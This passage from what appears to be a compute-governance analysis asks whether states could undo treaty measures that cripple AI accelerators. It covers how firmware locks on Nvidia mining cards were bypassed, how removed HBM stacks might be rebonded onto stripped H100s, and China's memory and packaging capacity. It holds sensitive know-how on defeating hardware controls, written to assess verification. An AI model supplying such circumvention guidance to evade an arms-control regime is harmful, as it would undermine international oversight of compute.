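One restriction was easy to avoid in some programs. After niconiconi changed two lines of the fluid-flow code to avoid the slow instruction, the program ran 3.4 times as fast and reached 90 per cent of the A100's speed. The memory limit looked much harder to get past, and niconiconi judged that modified firmware was unlikely to work because the card accepts only firmware that Nvidia has signed.

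### How the locks failed in 2026

In August 2026, King of Computer Media's *Best-value modded AI card appears! NVIDIA CMP 170HX mining card cracked* described a June paper by Jon Pry, a researcher at Arizona State University. Pry had reportedly used software alone to lift the card's limits on memory and arithmetic. The article also reported that a version sold with 10 GB could reach 80 GB, but Popular AI found that programs on that version froze or produced errors when they used more than about 40 GB.

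Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM* reported that free software raised the memory of Nvidia's mining GPUs from 8 GB to 64 GB in one version and from 10 GB to 40 GB in another. In the researchers' own talk at a hacker conference in Germany, *FACEB13D exploit*, Krohn (2026) also reported 64 GB of usable memory, along with 200 trillion operations per second. Krohn's team concluded that firmware, rather than faults or fuses in the die, had imposed these limits.

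That speed is about two thirds of an A100's peak of 312 trillion. The mining card also has about two thirds as many active cores as the A100, 70 compared with 108, so the software apparently removed the slowdown without enabling the disabled cores.

Fuses protected the rest until November, when Kate made a permanent hardware change that opened the full 80 GB and switched on more cores. In one test, the modified card did 18 per cent more 16-bit arithmetic than a retail A100. Ernicke reports that nine of the ten cards Kate examined gave 80 GB and the other gave 64 GB, and that Kate checked the memory by running real AI programs. Other owners have since repeated the result, although some have tried and failed. *An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU* (Leong, 2026) puts the cost at $8 in its headline.

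The number of data lines helps to explain these figures. TechPowerUp, a hardware database, lists 4,096 for the 8 GB version. At 1,024 per stack, that makes four active stacks, and four stacks of 16 GB hold exactly the 64 GB that the software recovered. The hardware change probably added a fifth. (Tom's Hardware puts six stacks on every GA100, but Ernicke's count of five fits the 80 GB total better.)

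As sold, the card seems to have used only 2 GB of each active stack, which is how it could lose most of its capacity but keep nearly all its bandwidth. Physically removing stacks reduces both capacity and bandwidth. An electronic lock meant to slow AI would have to shut off whole stacks or slow their connections.

The card's memory lock lasted almost five years, but that may be weak evidence that it was strong, because few people had a reason to attack it until AI made memory scarce and expensive. A state with 100,000 locked accelerators would have a far stronger reason, and more skilled people to do the work.

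On the other hand, Nvidia designed this lock to protect its prices, and could probably build a better one for a treaty. Kate argues that permanent changes to a secure chip should only add restrictions. Nobody seems to have published a similar unlock for the H100 or B200, whose security is newer. But a government would be locking chips that already exist, including any flaws built into them. Another Nvidia limit also failed in 2026, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Open-source USB tool unlocks Nvidia's half-speed GPU AI limiter on Windows*.

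### Spare memory on Blackwell chips

Nvidia's newer accelerators can change which parts of their memory they use long after manufacture. NVIDIA's *RMA Policy*, its rules for returning faulty GPUs, describes how this works on Blackwell chips such as the B200:

1. When the GPU finds an error it can't correct, it stops using the affected row of memory cells and uses a spare row instead.
2. If the same bank (one section of a memory die) needs a third replacement, the GPU looks for a spare HBM channel, one of the separate groups of data lines that serve a stack.
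3. If there is a spare channel and the repair succeeds, the GPU is ready for use again. If not, it goes on replacing rows until it reaches a limit, such as 512 replacements in total.

Some Blackwell packages therefore contain working memory that the processor does not normally use, and the chip can bring it into service without anyone opening the package. This shows that the mapping between addresses and physical memory is partly a setting, which someone who gained control of the firmware might be able to change. However, using this spare memory is a much smaller change than switching on a blocked stack, and it happens under Nvidia's control, so it doesn't show that an outsider could do the same.

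Inspectors should not rely on the amount of memory a chip reports, because the CMP 170HX reported 8 GB while its package contained about 80 GB.

### What physical removal buys

If someone finds a flaw in an electronic lock, they can copy software that exploits it to every chip of the same type at almost no cost. Even if the fix required a hardware change with $8 in parts per chip, the parts for 100,000 accelerators would cost only $800,000. The work could take place inside the data centre, without deliveries of memory that an inspector might notice.

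Removing the stacks makes cheating much more expensive. To restore 100,000 fully stripped H100s, a state would need 500,000 HBM stacks. These would cost $2 billion at the Shenzhen price of $4,000 each, although that price is for a newer type than the H100 uses. The state would also need a factory process to attach them, and would lose some of the chips doing so. Partial removal makes the missing stacks similarly hard to replace, since replacing four on each chip would take 400,000. But a country that mainly wanted to pretrain models might not bother replacing them, because the one stack left on each chip could be enough.

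Electronic locks could still be useful as a temporary measure. If an agreement covered two million chips, a factory might need years to mill off all their memory, and locks would offer some protection in the meantime.

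## Bonding memory back onto a stripped chip

A state could restore a stripped chip either by bonding new HBM stacks onto the old landing sites or by moving the logic die to a new interposer with fresh memory. Nobody has published a demonstration of either method on a stripped accelerator. Factories routinely do many of the same steps when they make new packages, but with clean parts and in a convenient order.

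| Step | In new production | Closest published evidence on used parts |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and repair the old pads | No equivalent | A patent on separate dies, wafers and substrates |
| Bond stacks to the interposer | Routine, on a flat wafer | Chip replacement in unglued particle detectors |
| Underfill the new stacks | Routine | None |
| Free the logic die and renew its microbumps | No equivalent | The same patent, for the microbumps only |
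| Make a matching interposer | Routine with the design files | Teardown images, but no copy |
| Start and calibrate the memory | Routine | One repair firm's advertisement |

### Cleaning the old landing sites

If the downgrade left a thin remnant of each stack, the state would first have to remove it and the underfill without tearing the pads. If someone melted the stacks off instead, the pads would already be exposed but would have uneven lumps of solder and scraps of resin on them.

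Small lumps matter because the joints are short. *New Approaches to Develop a Scalable 3D IC Assembly Method*, by Woychik, Lee and colleagues, describes bonding test dies to a silicon interposer at the packaging company Invensas, with a target joint height of about 35 microns. A lump 10 microns high under one corner of a stack could hold nearby microbumps off their pads.

An operator could soak up most of the old solder and bond the new stack to the rest, but each melting thickens the brittle layer between solder and pad. Woychik and colleagues wanted to keep this layer under 3 microns. It measured 1.2 microns where the solder had melted once and 2.1 to 2.8 microns where it had melted twice. A reused pad has already gone through the original assembly and the removal, so the new joint may start near or above the 3-micron limit. That might shorten the joint's life, although a state that needs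 the chip quickly might not need it to last many years.

The more thorough method is to strip the pads and rebuild them. Arvin, McLaughlin and colleagues (2021), in *Flip Chip Packaging Rework*, an IBM patent, describe how:

1. A series of liquid etchants dissolves one layer at a time: the solder, the brittle layer, then the nickel, copper and titanium beneath it.
2. An oxygen plasma roughens the surrounding plastic so that new metal will stick.
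3. A machine deposits thin new layers of titanium and copper.
4. The factory prints a pattern of openings over the pads and plates fresh copper, nickel and solder into them.

The patent applies this to separate dies, wafers and substrates. A finished accelerator would be much harder to treat this way, because the etchants could attack other exposed metal and the machines for steps 3 and 4 are designed for a flat, clean wafer. If removing the memory tore out a pad and the wire leading to it, plating new metal would not restore the connection.

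### Bonding one stack at a time

According to SemiAnalysis, in ordinary CoWoS production the factory coats the interposer wafer with flux (a chemical that clears oxide off the metal), places the logic dies and HBM stacks on it, and bakes the wafer to melt all the solder at once. Baking a stripped chip to reattach memory would also melt the joints under its logic die.

Thermocompression bonding avoids this. A heated head picks up one stack, lines it up with the pads, presses it down, melts its solder for a few seconds and holds it at the right height while the joints set. According to a 2022 NASA presentation, baking heats the parts by less than 1°C per second and takes a few minutes, while thermocompression heats them by 100 to 200°C per second. Thermocompression also has many more settings to get right, including the force, the position of the head and the temperature at each stage.

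Bonding machines are precise enough for this work. ASMPT sells one that can press with up to 300 newtons, heat to 400°C and keep the die level to within 3 microns over 33 millimetres, according to *Thermocompression Bonding with Active Oxide Removal*, by Eitan, the company's chief scientist. Eitan gives the usual placement error as under 2 microns, which microbumps roughly a tenth of a millimetre apart can easily tolerate.

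Height is harder to control than position, as the Invensas experiment shows. The experiment used an interposer 100 microns thick, like the H100's, and dies measuring 10 by 12 millimetres, close to the size of an HBM stack. The bonding head reached 305°C for five seconds while the stage underneath stayed at 130°C, well below the solder's melting point.

The most important setting was how far the head moved down after the solder melted. In the final round of tests, 6 or 8 microns left some joints open, 12 microns squeezed solder across to neighbouring joints, and only 10 microns worked. Woychik and colleagues then built 36 assemblies at that setting, and 33 passed the electrical test. The other three failed because of broken wiring inside the test dies, not bad solder joints.

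This is good evidence that the bonding step works on new parts. But the dies were single pieces of silicon, and a memory stack is harder to heat evenly. Eitan notes that some manufacturers put a polymer film, which conducts heat less well, between the memory dies. The head would have to melt the solder at the bottom of the stack without damaging the joints higher up.

### Why a finished package is harder than a wafer

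Woychik and colleagues used a vacuum to hold their bare interposer flat during bonding. On an accelerator the interposer is already fixed to a thick organic substrate, and a vacuum can't pull the whole package flat.

Suppose a package 50 millimetres wide curves like a shallow bowl, with its edges 100 microns higher than its centre. The bonding head can tilt to follow a slope, but it cannot bend the stack to follow the curve. The departure from flatness under part of the package shrinks with the square of that part's width, so under a stack 11 millimetres wide it is roughly 100 × (11/50)², or about 5 microns. That is more than the 4-micron difference at Invensas between the setting that left open joints and the one that caused bridges.

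The 100-micron figure is an assumption, and a real package would not curve so evenly, because the logic die stiffens the middle. Taller solder caps would tolerate more unevenness. But the package changes shape as it warms, so an operator would have to measure its shape at the bonding temperature. Chips whose memory was removed in slightly different ways may each need their own settings.

There is also less room to work. The factory can place parts on a wafer before any mould compound surrounds them, but a new stack on a stripped chip has to fit into a gap beside the logic die, perhaps with old mould on the other sides. Flux and dirt can collect in the corners of the gap, and the hot bonding head must not touch the logic die.

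These difficulties don't make rebonding impossible. Woychik and colleagues list four assembly orders for new packages, and one of them mounts the interposer on the substrate before adding the dies, as rebonding would require. But their results are for an order in which the dies go on first.

### Filling the gap and checking the joints

After bonding, the operator has to fill the gap under the stack with resin, usually by putting liquid underfill along the edge and letting it creep in. NASA reports that trapped bubbles become a problem when joints are about 100 microns apart and get worse as the spacing approaches 50 microns. HBM's joint spacing is in this range. Old moulding compound around the landing site would also leave the resin fewer edges to enter from.

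The alternative is a paste or film that is applied before bonding and cures in seconds while the head presses the stack down. But NASA warns that low-volume manufacturers can have trouble with this process. It can leave defects that ordinary non-destructive tests don't detect and that cause early failures even in parts that passed screening. A rebonding plant with thousands of chips to practise on might solve this, but a small workshop probably would not.

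An X-ray can show solder bridges and badly misplaced stacks. The operator has to switch the chip on and test it to find open joints and faulty memory cells. The new stack must also be level with the logic die, or the cooler will not touch both.

### Moving the processor to a new interposer

If the landing sites are too damaged to reuse, a state could abandon the old interposer and save only the logic die. This is much more work, but the factory can then bond the memory and processor to a clean, flat wafer in the normal way.

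The H100's logic die has almost six times the area of an HBM4 stack. If its microbumps are as dense as those under the stack, it has about 94,000 of them, all set in underfill. Heating the die and pulling it off would be very risky. It might be better to turn the package over and grind away the substrate and interposer, since neither has to survive. Nobody seems to have published this on an accelerator. It is more delicate than grinding off memory, because a die's microbumps are on the same side as its circuits, and the grinding would have to stop within a few tens of microns of the wiring being saved.

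The state would then need to renew the microbumps. Arvin and colleagues suggest setting loose dies into an artificial wafer, which ordinary factory equipment can process like a new wafer. Their patent also allows for an extra layer of wiring that repositions the contacts, so the recovered die could connect to parts with a different layout. They give no results for a processor taken from a finished package.

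The new interposer has to match the logic die, and Synopsys' *Designing High-Bandwidth Memory Interfaces for HBM3* explains that each chip needs its own interposer design. Without Nvidia's or TSMC's files, a state would have to work out the design from existing chips. It could destroy a few H100s by polishing away their interposers layer by layer and photographing the wiring. Laboratories can already do some of this imaging, since TechInsights' teardown of the B300 covers the boundary between memory and interposer. Nobody has publicly built a working copy this way.

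Copying an interposer is still far easier than copying a processor. An interposer is mostly passive wiring, with much larger features than the transistors in the logic die, and engineers could copy it exactly without knowing what every wire does. The wires would need the right length and thickness to carry fast signals, and the copy would need to include any capacitors that steady the power supply. But the engineers would have to succeed only once for each type of chip.

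The B200 would be harder because both of its logic dies have to survive and then exchange data with each other through the new interposer. That interposer needs silicon bridges in the right places or other wiring just as dense.

Damaging the landing sites during a downgrade blocks the easier recovery method but does not rule out recovery, because the logic die is still available for a new package.

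### Which memory would fit

A stripped chip should accept HBM stacks from any manufacturer if they are the same generation as the originals. The standards body JEDEC fixes the exact pattern of bumps under a stack, as Murdock of the chip-design company Synopsys explains in Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM3*. Switching to a different generation is less straightforward.

| New memory | On an H100 built for HBM3 |
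|---|---|
| HBM2E | Would not work on the old sites |
| HBM3 | Should fit and work |
| HBM3E | Should fit and work, with suitable firmware |
| HBM4 | Would not fit the old sites |

HBM2E and HBM3 both have 1,024 data lines but group them differently. According to Synopsys' *What Designers Need to Know About HBM3*, HBM3 has 32 groups of 32 lines and sends data in bursts of eight, while HBM2E has 16 groups of 64 and sends bursts of four. The memory controller, the part of the processor that runs the memory, has to be built for the type it uses. Nvidia sells a PCIe version of the H100 with HBM2E, so the logic die can apparently work with either type in a suitable package. HBM2E might be an option for a state that was making new interposers anyway.

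HBM3E is the most promising substitute for HBM3. Siemens (2026) describes it as pin-compatible and able to work with existing HBM3 controllers. It would run well below its rated speed, because each data line on an H100 carries about 5.2 gigabits per second (670 GB/s per stack, times eight bits, divided by 1,024 lines), and Siemens gives a range of 9.2 to 12.4 for HBM3E. Nvidia already pairs HBM3E with the same processor design in the H200, so a state that bonded it onto an H100 might give the chip more memory than it had originally.

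HBM4 has 2,048 data lines and a larger footprint than HBM3. JEDEC calls it backward compatible with HBM3 controllers, meaning that one controller can support both types, not that HBM4 will work on an older accelerator. JEDEC's 2024 announcement said the two would still need different interposers. According to SemiAnalysis, HBM4 also needs extra power supplies beside the memory connections. The H100 was designed before the HBM4 standard existed, so even on a new interposer it probably could not use HBM4 without an additional chip to translate between them.

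Some future stacks may not be interchangeable even within one generation. Semiconductor Engineering expects large customers, including Nvidia, to order HBM4 with custom base dies that take over some of the processor's work, so a standard HBM4 stack could not replace one of these custom stacks.

### Starting and calibrating the memory

New memory that fits and has good joints still needs the processor to recognise it. The details of Nvidia's process are not public, but a processor with HBM generally has to do the following at start-up:

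1. It identifies the stacks. Each has a test port that can report its maker, capacity and serial number.
2. It sets the delays that this type of memory needs between one command and the next.
3. It calibrates the link by sending known patterns and adjusting the timing of its signals until the data comes back correctly.
4. It tests for faults and works around those it can.

Calibration should help a rebonded chip, because it corrects for small electrical differences between one set of joints and another. It cannot repair an open joint, but HBM has some spare data lines. *2.5D Packages*, a presentation by proteanTecs, which sells chip-monitoring technology, describes software that finds weak microbumps and switches to spare ones at the next start-up. A stack with one or two bad data connections might therefore still work, but spare lines would not fix a short between power and ground.

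Stacks from different makers need different settings. Semiconductor Engineering's *Are You Ready For HBM4?* advises designers to make the built-in test programmable because delays, address ranges and timings vary by supplier. On an Nvidia GPU, these settings come from signed firmware, so a state could not simply add support for a new memory type.

Gaming cards have a similar problem. An anonymous reply in a forum thread, *hello i have gtx 980ti with bad 1vram*, advises someone fitting another maker's memory to install firmware from a card that originally used that memory. This is weak evidence about accelerators, but the same approach might work on an H100 if Nvidia had signed firmware for a matching product with that memory. An H100 might not accept firmware meant for an H200, even though both use the same logic die design.

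If a state used the same model of stack that Nvidia used, the firmware would probably accept it. To reject the replacement, the firmware would need to store the serial numbers of the original stacks or require some other proof of origin, and there is no public evidence that Nvidia's firmware does either. If Ensei does replace stacks on the H100, as it advertises, the existing firmware accepts replacements.

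An unfamiliar brand of HBM is more likely to fail, but a state that made its own could design around the problem. It could build the stack to report the identity of a supported model and work with that model's timings. The firmware would have no obvious way to detect the substitution. If the original firmware had been replaced under the agreement with a version for chips without memory, the state would also have to restore the original, which it could copy from any intact H100.

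### How many chips would survive

The calculation for untested new stacks also applies to rebonding. If each replacement stack works with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *n* stacks on a chip work with probability *pⁿ*. The values of *p* below are illustrative, because nobody has published a rebonding yield for an accelerator.

| Chance that each stack works | H100, all five work | B200, all eight work |
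|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 92% |
| 95% | 77% | 66% |
| 90% | 59% | 43% |
| 85% | 44% | 27% |
| 80% | 33% | 17% |

Even a modest failure rate per stack would waste many stacks. If each bond succeeded 90 per cent of the time, all eight stacks on a B200 would work in about 43 per cent of attempts. A state that discarded every B200 with a bad stack would therefore use about 19 stacks for each working chip (8 ÷ 0.43).

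The best measured replacement rates come from particle physics. Detectors at the Large Hadron Collider contain silicon sensors with many small readout chips bonded to them by microbumps, and physicists sometimes had to replace a bad chip. Wermes reports in *Pixel Detectors* that for the ATLAS detector, where the bumps were 50 microns apart, replacement succeeded 99 per cent of the time with solder and 80 per cent with indium, a softer metal. He attributes most of the difference to the flatter indium bumps, which made leftover dirt more harmful.

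*Building CMS Pixel Barrel Detectur Modules*, by König, Hörmann and colleagues, reports that 60 of 71 replacement chips for another detector, CMS, were good, or about 85 per cent. Chips had either fewer than 12 bad bumps or about 1,000. The team replaced all 16 chips on one module almost perfectly. *The CMS Phase-1 Pixel Detector Upgrade* (2020) reports that, in a later upgrade to CMS, replacing bad chips raised the share of good modules from about 85 per cent to over 90.

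These figures show that people can replace finely bonded chips with good results, but the figures are probably too optimistic for an accelerator, for two reasons.

*Development of an Indium Bump Bond Process for Silicon Pixel Detectors*, by Brönnimann and colleagues, describes the process used for the first CMS modules. The physicists replaced bad chips before adding any glue or underfill. A heated tool grips the bad chip with a vacuum and lifts it off, which works only because the bumps alone hold it in place. Once the team glues the module to its base, they can no longer repair it. Even for repairs made before gluing, they did not expect the replacement chip's joints to be as good as the originals.

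Detectors also tolerate bad joints much better than memory stacks do. A failed bump usually disables one pixel out of thousands, so a detector chip with ten bad bumps still counts as excellent. Ten bad joints could easily make a memory stack unusable.

This standard is demanding because there are so many joints. *CATCH* (2025), a cost model for packages with several dies, calculates the yield of a soldered assembly by raising the chance that one joint works to the power of the number of joints, then multiplying by the chance that each die is correctly aligned. *Module Stress Correlation for 2.5D TSV-based Heterogeneous Package* (Jung, Pham and colleagues, 2025) says current HBM has roughly 4,000 connections. Wermes reports that about one bump in 10,000 was bad on the ATLAS modules. At that rate, a stack would have a 67 per cent chance of having no bad joints (0.9999⁴⁰⁰⁰), and all five stacks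 on an H100 would have a 14 per cent chance. For a 95 per cent chance per stack, no more than about one joint in 78,000 could fail. Spare data lines and duplicate power connections relax this requirement, but nobody outside the manufacturers knows by how much.

A cheating state would not need every stack to work. If *p*, the chance of successfully bonding each stack, is 85 per cent, only 44 per cent of H100s would get all five stacks back, but 84 per cent would get at least four. A chip with one bad stack could still be used if that stack caused no short circuit and the firmware could run without it. Even a single working stack would make the chip useful for pretraining. The state could also retry failed sites. If a second attempt were as likely to succeed as the first, 89 per cent of chips would have all five stacks working, although each attempt would heat the package again and might damage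 the pads.

Assuming that failures are independent may also be too pessimistic. Several stacks could fail together on a badly warped package, while all of them might bond successfully to a flat one. For the same average *p*, clustered failures leave more chips fully working.

Most of the loss in moving a logic die to a new interposer would probably come before the final assembly, when the operator frees the die and renews its microbumps. The final assembly would be close to normal production, and TrendForce (2026) reports that TSMC's CoWoS yields are above 98 per cent. If a state could match that yield, moving the dies of H100s would produce more working chips than reusing their landing sites at 95 per cent per stack, as long as at least 79 per cent of the dies survived being freed and rebumped (0.77 ÷ 0.98). Nobody has published a survival rate for that step either.

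## Whether a state could rebond memory at scale

Restoring ten stripped chips in a workshop would prove that rebonding works. To regain its computing power, however, a state would have to restore hundreds of thousands of chips, which would require both packaging lines and a large supply of HBM.

Rebonding memory to a million H100s would take five million stacks. If the state moved the logic dies to new interposers, it would also need a million of those. An H100's logic die and six memory positions cover about 1,500 square millimetres, so the interposer is probably about twice the normal printing limit. About 25 interposers of that size fit on a standard 300-millimetre wafer, so a million would take about 40,000 wafers.

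### Taiwan, South Korea and the United States

AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a summary of a Taiwanese news report, puts TSMC's CoWoS capacity at about 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and says the company plans to double it by 2028. At the end-of-2026 rate, TSMC would process 40,000 wafers in about nine days.

Taiwan would get most of the memory from South Korea. SK hynix and Samsung earned 83 per cent of the world's HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures in Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). In its 2026 comparison of Huawei and Nvidia, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips this year and use about 52 per cent of the world's HBM. If each chip carries eight stacks, the world makes about 90 million stacks a year, so five million is about three weeks' output.

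South Korea has a domestic supply of the memory, and the 2026 smuggling reports describe packaging companies there bonding it to processors, although nobody seems to have published their capacity. The United States has Micron, which earned 18 per cent of HBM revenue, but that figure doesn't show how much of the memory is made in the country. TSMC also makes chips in Arizona, though according to AsiaAI.FYI it is an open question how many of them the company can package there instead of shipping them to Taiwan.

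All these lines are busy with new chips, and TSMC can't meet current demand. To use them, a government would have to displace paying customers' orders. If it did, and if rebonding worked at all well, it could probably restore a million H100s within months.

China is the harder case, because it has plenty of packaging plants and very little memory.

### China's packaging plants

The most detailed public evidence comes from SJ Semiconductor, a packaging company in Jiangsu province. According to its half-year report, *2026 年半年度报告* (2026), the company mass-produces packages with silicon interposers up to about three times the printing limit. That is large enough for an H100. It can also make microbumps 20 microns apart, much closer together than HBM needs.

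A B200 would be harder, since its interposer needs silicon bridges. SJ Semiconductor reports that it has developed a process for bridge interposers six times the reticle limit, but it has not started volume production.

Its capacity is less clear. *半导体材料跟踪点评* (Chen and Chen, 2025), a stockbroker's note, describes two of the company's projects, which should together produce 16,000 wafers of multi-chip packages a month when complete. At that rate, the 40,000 wafers for a million H100s would take two and a half months. But 16,000 is a design figure for finished plants, and some of the wafers may be for simpler products such as phone chips. If only a quarter of the capacity were suitable, the job would take ten months.

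The company's revenue from multi-chip packaging rose by only 2.6 per cent in the first half of 2026, despite strong demand for AI chips. The company reports a shortage of important materials for this work, which may explain the slow growth. In May and June it began building two more plants, costing 9.8 billion and 10 billion yuan.

Other companies are expanding too. Shen (2026) reports in *China's JCET to build new plant in Shanghai* that JCET, China's largest packaging firm, is building a $1.15 billion plant in the city. Li (2026) reports in *20 of China's OSATs push into advanced packaging amid EUV curbs* that specialist packaging houses and startups have now joined the biggest firms in the effort. Nobody seems to have published China's total monthly capacity for interposer-based packages.

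Huawei's production gives a rough idea of how much memory China can bond. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 the company will make 430,000 Ascend 910Cs, with eight HBM stacks each, and 320,000 Ascend 950DTs, a newer model with four. Together they need about 4.7 million stacks, nearly as many as a million H100s. Chinese plants presumably do most of the bonding. Most of the memory came from abroad and is running out, so some of the plants' production lines may soon be mostly idle.

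Some evidence suggests that packaging capacity could limit rebonding. Li (2026) argues in *JCET's US$1.1bn expansion shows where China's AI chip crunch is moving* that packaging and testing are becoming the bottleneck for Chinese AI chips. Huawei's future designs will also take up capacity because they put more silicon in each package. Still, a state that prioritized rebonding could probably find the packaging lines for it, even if other products had to wait.

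### Bonding machines

In May 2025, TechPowerUp relayed a Korean report that JCET had bought thermocompression bonders normally used to make 12-die HBM3E stacks. The H100's stacks have only eight memory dies. JCET probably wanted the machines to join memory dies to each other, but attaching a finished stack to an interposer is a similar job.

Rebonding memory at scale would not take many machines. If each bond takes a full minute, including alignment, and each machine runs half the time, one machine could attach about 263,000 stacks a year, and 19 machines could attach about five million. Building an eight-die stack one die at a time takes about eight bonds, and attaching the stack takes only one more, so a country with enough machines to make memory this way should also have enough to attach it.

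Researchers disagree about whether China can freely buy the machines used to bond HBM. Zakaria (2025) writes in *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* that export controls do not cover them. In their September 2025 article on Huawei, Patel and colleagues write that the controls do restrict HBM3 bonders from the Korean company Hanmi, but that older machines can do the work more slowly. TrendForce puts Hanmi's share of the HBM3E bonder market at 90 per cent and describes its only Chinese rival, PrecisioNext, as unproven in mass production. More Chinese competitors may follow, since Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* names three other companies developing tools to assemble HBM.

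This disagreement matters for how fast China can make HBM. It matters much less for rebonding, which needs a few dozen machines.

### The foreign stockpile

Chinese companies bought about 13 million HBM stacks before the US export ban took full effect at the end of 2024. Patel and colleagues report that Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly, including 7 million in the month between the rule's announcement and its compliance deadline.

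Thirteen million stacks would be enough for 2.6 million H100s if they were all the right type, but Epoch AI describes the stockpile as largely HBM2E. That memory would suit older accelerators but not an H100 on its original interposer.

Most of the stockpile is probably gone as well. Patel and colleagues expected China to run out by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's model has it lasting somewhat longer:

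- Huawei received about 80 per cent of the stacks, or 10.4 million.
- By the end of 2025 it had made about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. If a fifth of the packages failed, this used about 7.6 million stacks.
- That would leave 2.8 million, and memory smuggled in during 2025 saved roughly another 1.5 million for later use.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the rest in 2026. Its estimate is based on production figures, since no outsider has counted the stacks, and does not trace the fifth of the stockpile that went to other companies.

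Another buying rush could follow if governments announced a memory-removal agreement months before it took effect. A state that stockpiled five million HBM3 stacks in that time would need only the packaging lines to rebond them.

### How much memory China makes

Most Chinese HBM comes from ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the country's largest maker of DRAM. Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, while Grunewald and Akula, writing in AI Frontiers, forecast about 7 million from all Chinese makers. Grunewald and Akula wrote "dies", but they must have meant stacks, because they calculated that 7 million would be enough for about 600,000 chips with eight stacks each, after losing 30 per cent in packaging.

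So far, the lower forecast looks more accurate. Mujtaba reports in *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* that CXMT's HBM3 has slipped to the second half of 2026. In late October, Reuters reported that CXMT would begin limited production of HBM3E within two months, although only 20 to 30 per cent of its output was usable, compared with about 70 per cent at SK hynix.

CXMT has also put few of its wafers into HBM, partly because ordinary memory has become so expensive that it now earns CXMT better margins than HBM would. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate that HBM took about 5,000 of CXMT's 265,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and will take about 30,000 by the end of 2026.

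Nobody has published a count of stacks, but Epoch AI's figures allow an estimate. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese-made HBM will be enough for about 240,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026, or 960,000 stacks in working chips. It assumes Huawei gets three quarters of CXMT's HBM and all the HBM from XMC, which is about a tenth of CXMT's size. If a fifth of the packages fail, China's total output is about 1.5 million stacks.

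CXMT's HBM output should rise quickly. Raising its yield from 25 to 70 per cent would give it nearly three times as many stacks from the same wafers. Wang and colleagues also expect it to use 55,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI estimates that ten times Huawei's domestic supply in 2028 would cost just over $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte. That implies a domestic supply of about 270 million gigabytes, or 11 million stacks of 24 GB.

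There are reasons to doubt this growth. An analysis cited by AI Frontiers found that CXMT had probably bought enough equipment for HBM production through 2026 or 2027, after which expansion would get harder. CXMT is also adopting SK hynix's method of joining all the dies in a stack at once. Zakaria explains that this method depends on a moulding compound that SK hynix developed with its supplier over several years, and expects CXMT to need years to do the same.

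However, an H100 does not need very advanced memory. Zakaria expects CXMT to struggle with HBM4E, but that is three generations beyond what the H100 needs. A source told Reuters that CXMT's HBM3E performs more like SK hynix's HBM3, the type the H100 uses. Compatibility is a more serious problem. Tom's Hardware describes the memory in Huawei's 950 series as proprietary, and if CXMT is making stacks to Huawei's design, it might have to switch to the standard design before its stacks would fit an Nvidia landing site.

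### How long a million chips would take

The table shows how long China would need to make the memory for a million working H100s if it used all its HBM for this instead of for new chips. The column with losses assumes that 90 per cent of stacks bond successfully and that China discards any chip with a stack that fails to bond. It would then need about 8.5 million stacks and 1.7 million stripped chips.

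| Stacks made per year | Five per chip | Five per chip, with losses | One per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million (2026, from Epoch AI's figures) | 3.3 years | 5.6 years | 8 months |
| 2 million (Patel and colleagues' 2026 forecast) | 2.5 years | 4.2 years | 6 months |
| 7 million (AI Frontiers' 2026 forecast) | 9 months | 15 months | 7 weeks |
| 11 million (Huawei's 2028 supply, from Epoch AI's figures) | 5 months | 9 months | 5 weeks |

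If half the HBM went into new chips, all the times in the table would double. There would also be an initial delay while the memory was made. Epoch AI allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the accelerator that uses it.

At the 2026 rate, full restoration is slow enough that stripping the memory looks fairly close to destroying the accelerators. But if Chinese production grows as forecast, an agreement that depended on the memory shortage would lose most of its protection by 2028.

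The last column is the most worrying because a single stack is enough to make an H100 useful for pretraining. A state that mainly wanted to train models would have no reason to fill all five positions. It could put one stack on each chip and have a million such chips after about eight months of production, even at the 2026 rate. It would also need firmware that accepts a single stack.

Smuggling would add a little HBM. Epoch AI guesses that enough will be smuggled in 2026 for about 80,000 Ascend 950DTs, which is 320,000 stacks. That would fill all five positions on 64,000 H100s, or one position on each of 320,000. Epoch AI bases this estimate partly on the sales figures of companies suspected of smuggling and calls it highly speculative.

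### If the removed stacks still work

These times assume the state has to make or buy new memory. If the original factory lifted the stacks off carefully and someone stored them, the state would already have five million stacks of the right generation, and the H100's firmware would recognise them.

If every stack worked, the memory shortage would no longer matter. The 19 bonding machines in the earlier example could attach all five million in a year, and 38 could do it in six months, plus the time to set up the line.

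Some stacks would probably fail after removal and storage, but the working ones would still save the state time. If half of them still worked, the state would need another 2.5 million, which would take 20 months at the 2026 rate, compared with 40 months for all 5 million. If it wanted only one stack per chip, it could supply all million chips from storage even if four out of five stacks had failed.

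The state would still have to clean the old stacks and renew their microbumps, and nobody has shown how well that works on used HBM. If the factory removed the stacks by milling, it would destroy them and leave none to store.

### Rebonding or building new chips

Each HBM stack that goes onto an old H100 is one fewer for a new accelerator. The best new Chinese alternative is Huawei's 950DT, which does about half as much arithmetic as an H100.

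| | Rebonded H100 | New Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| HBM stacks | 5 | 4 |
| Arithmetic speed, in H100s | 1 | 0.5 |
| Arithmetic speed per stack, in H100s | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4 TB/s |
| Memory bandwidth per stack | 0.67 TB/s | 1 TB/s |

Before losses, a state gets nearly 60 per cent more arithmetic from a memory stack on an H100 than on the new chip, but a third less memory bandwidth. The new chip is therefore the better use of scarce memory for generating text.

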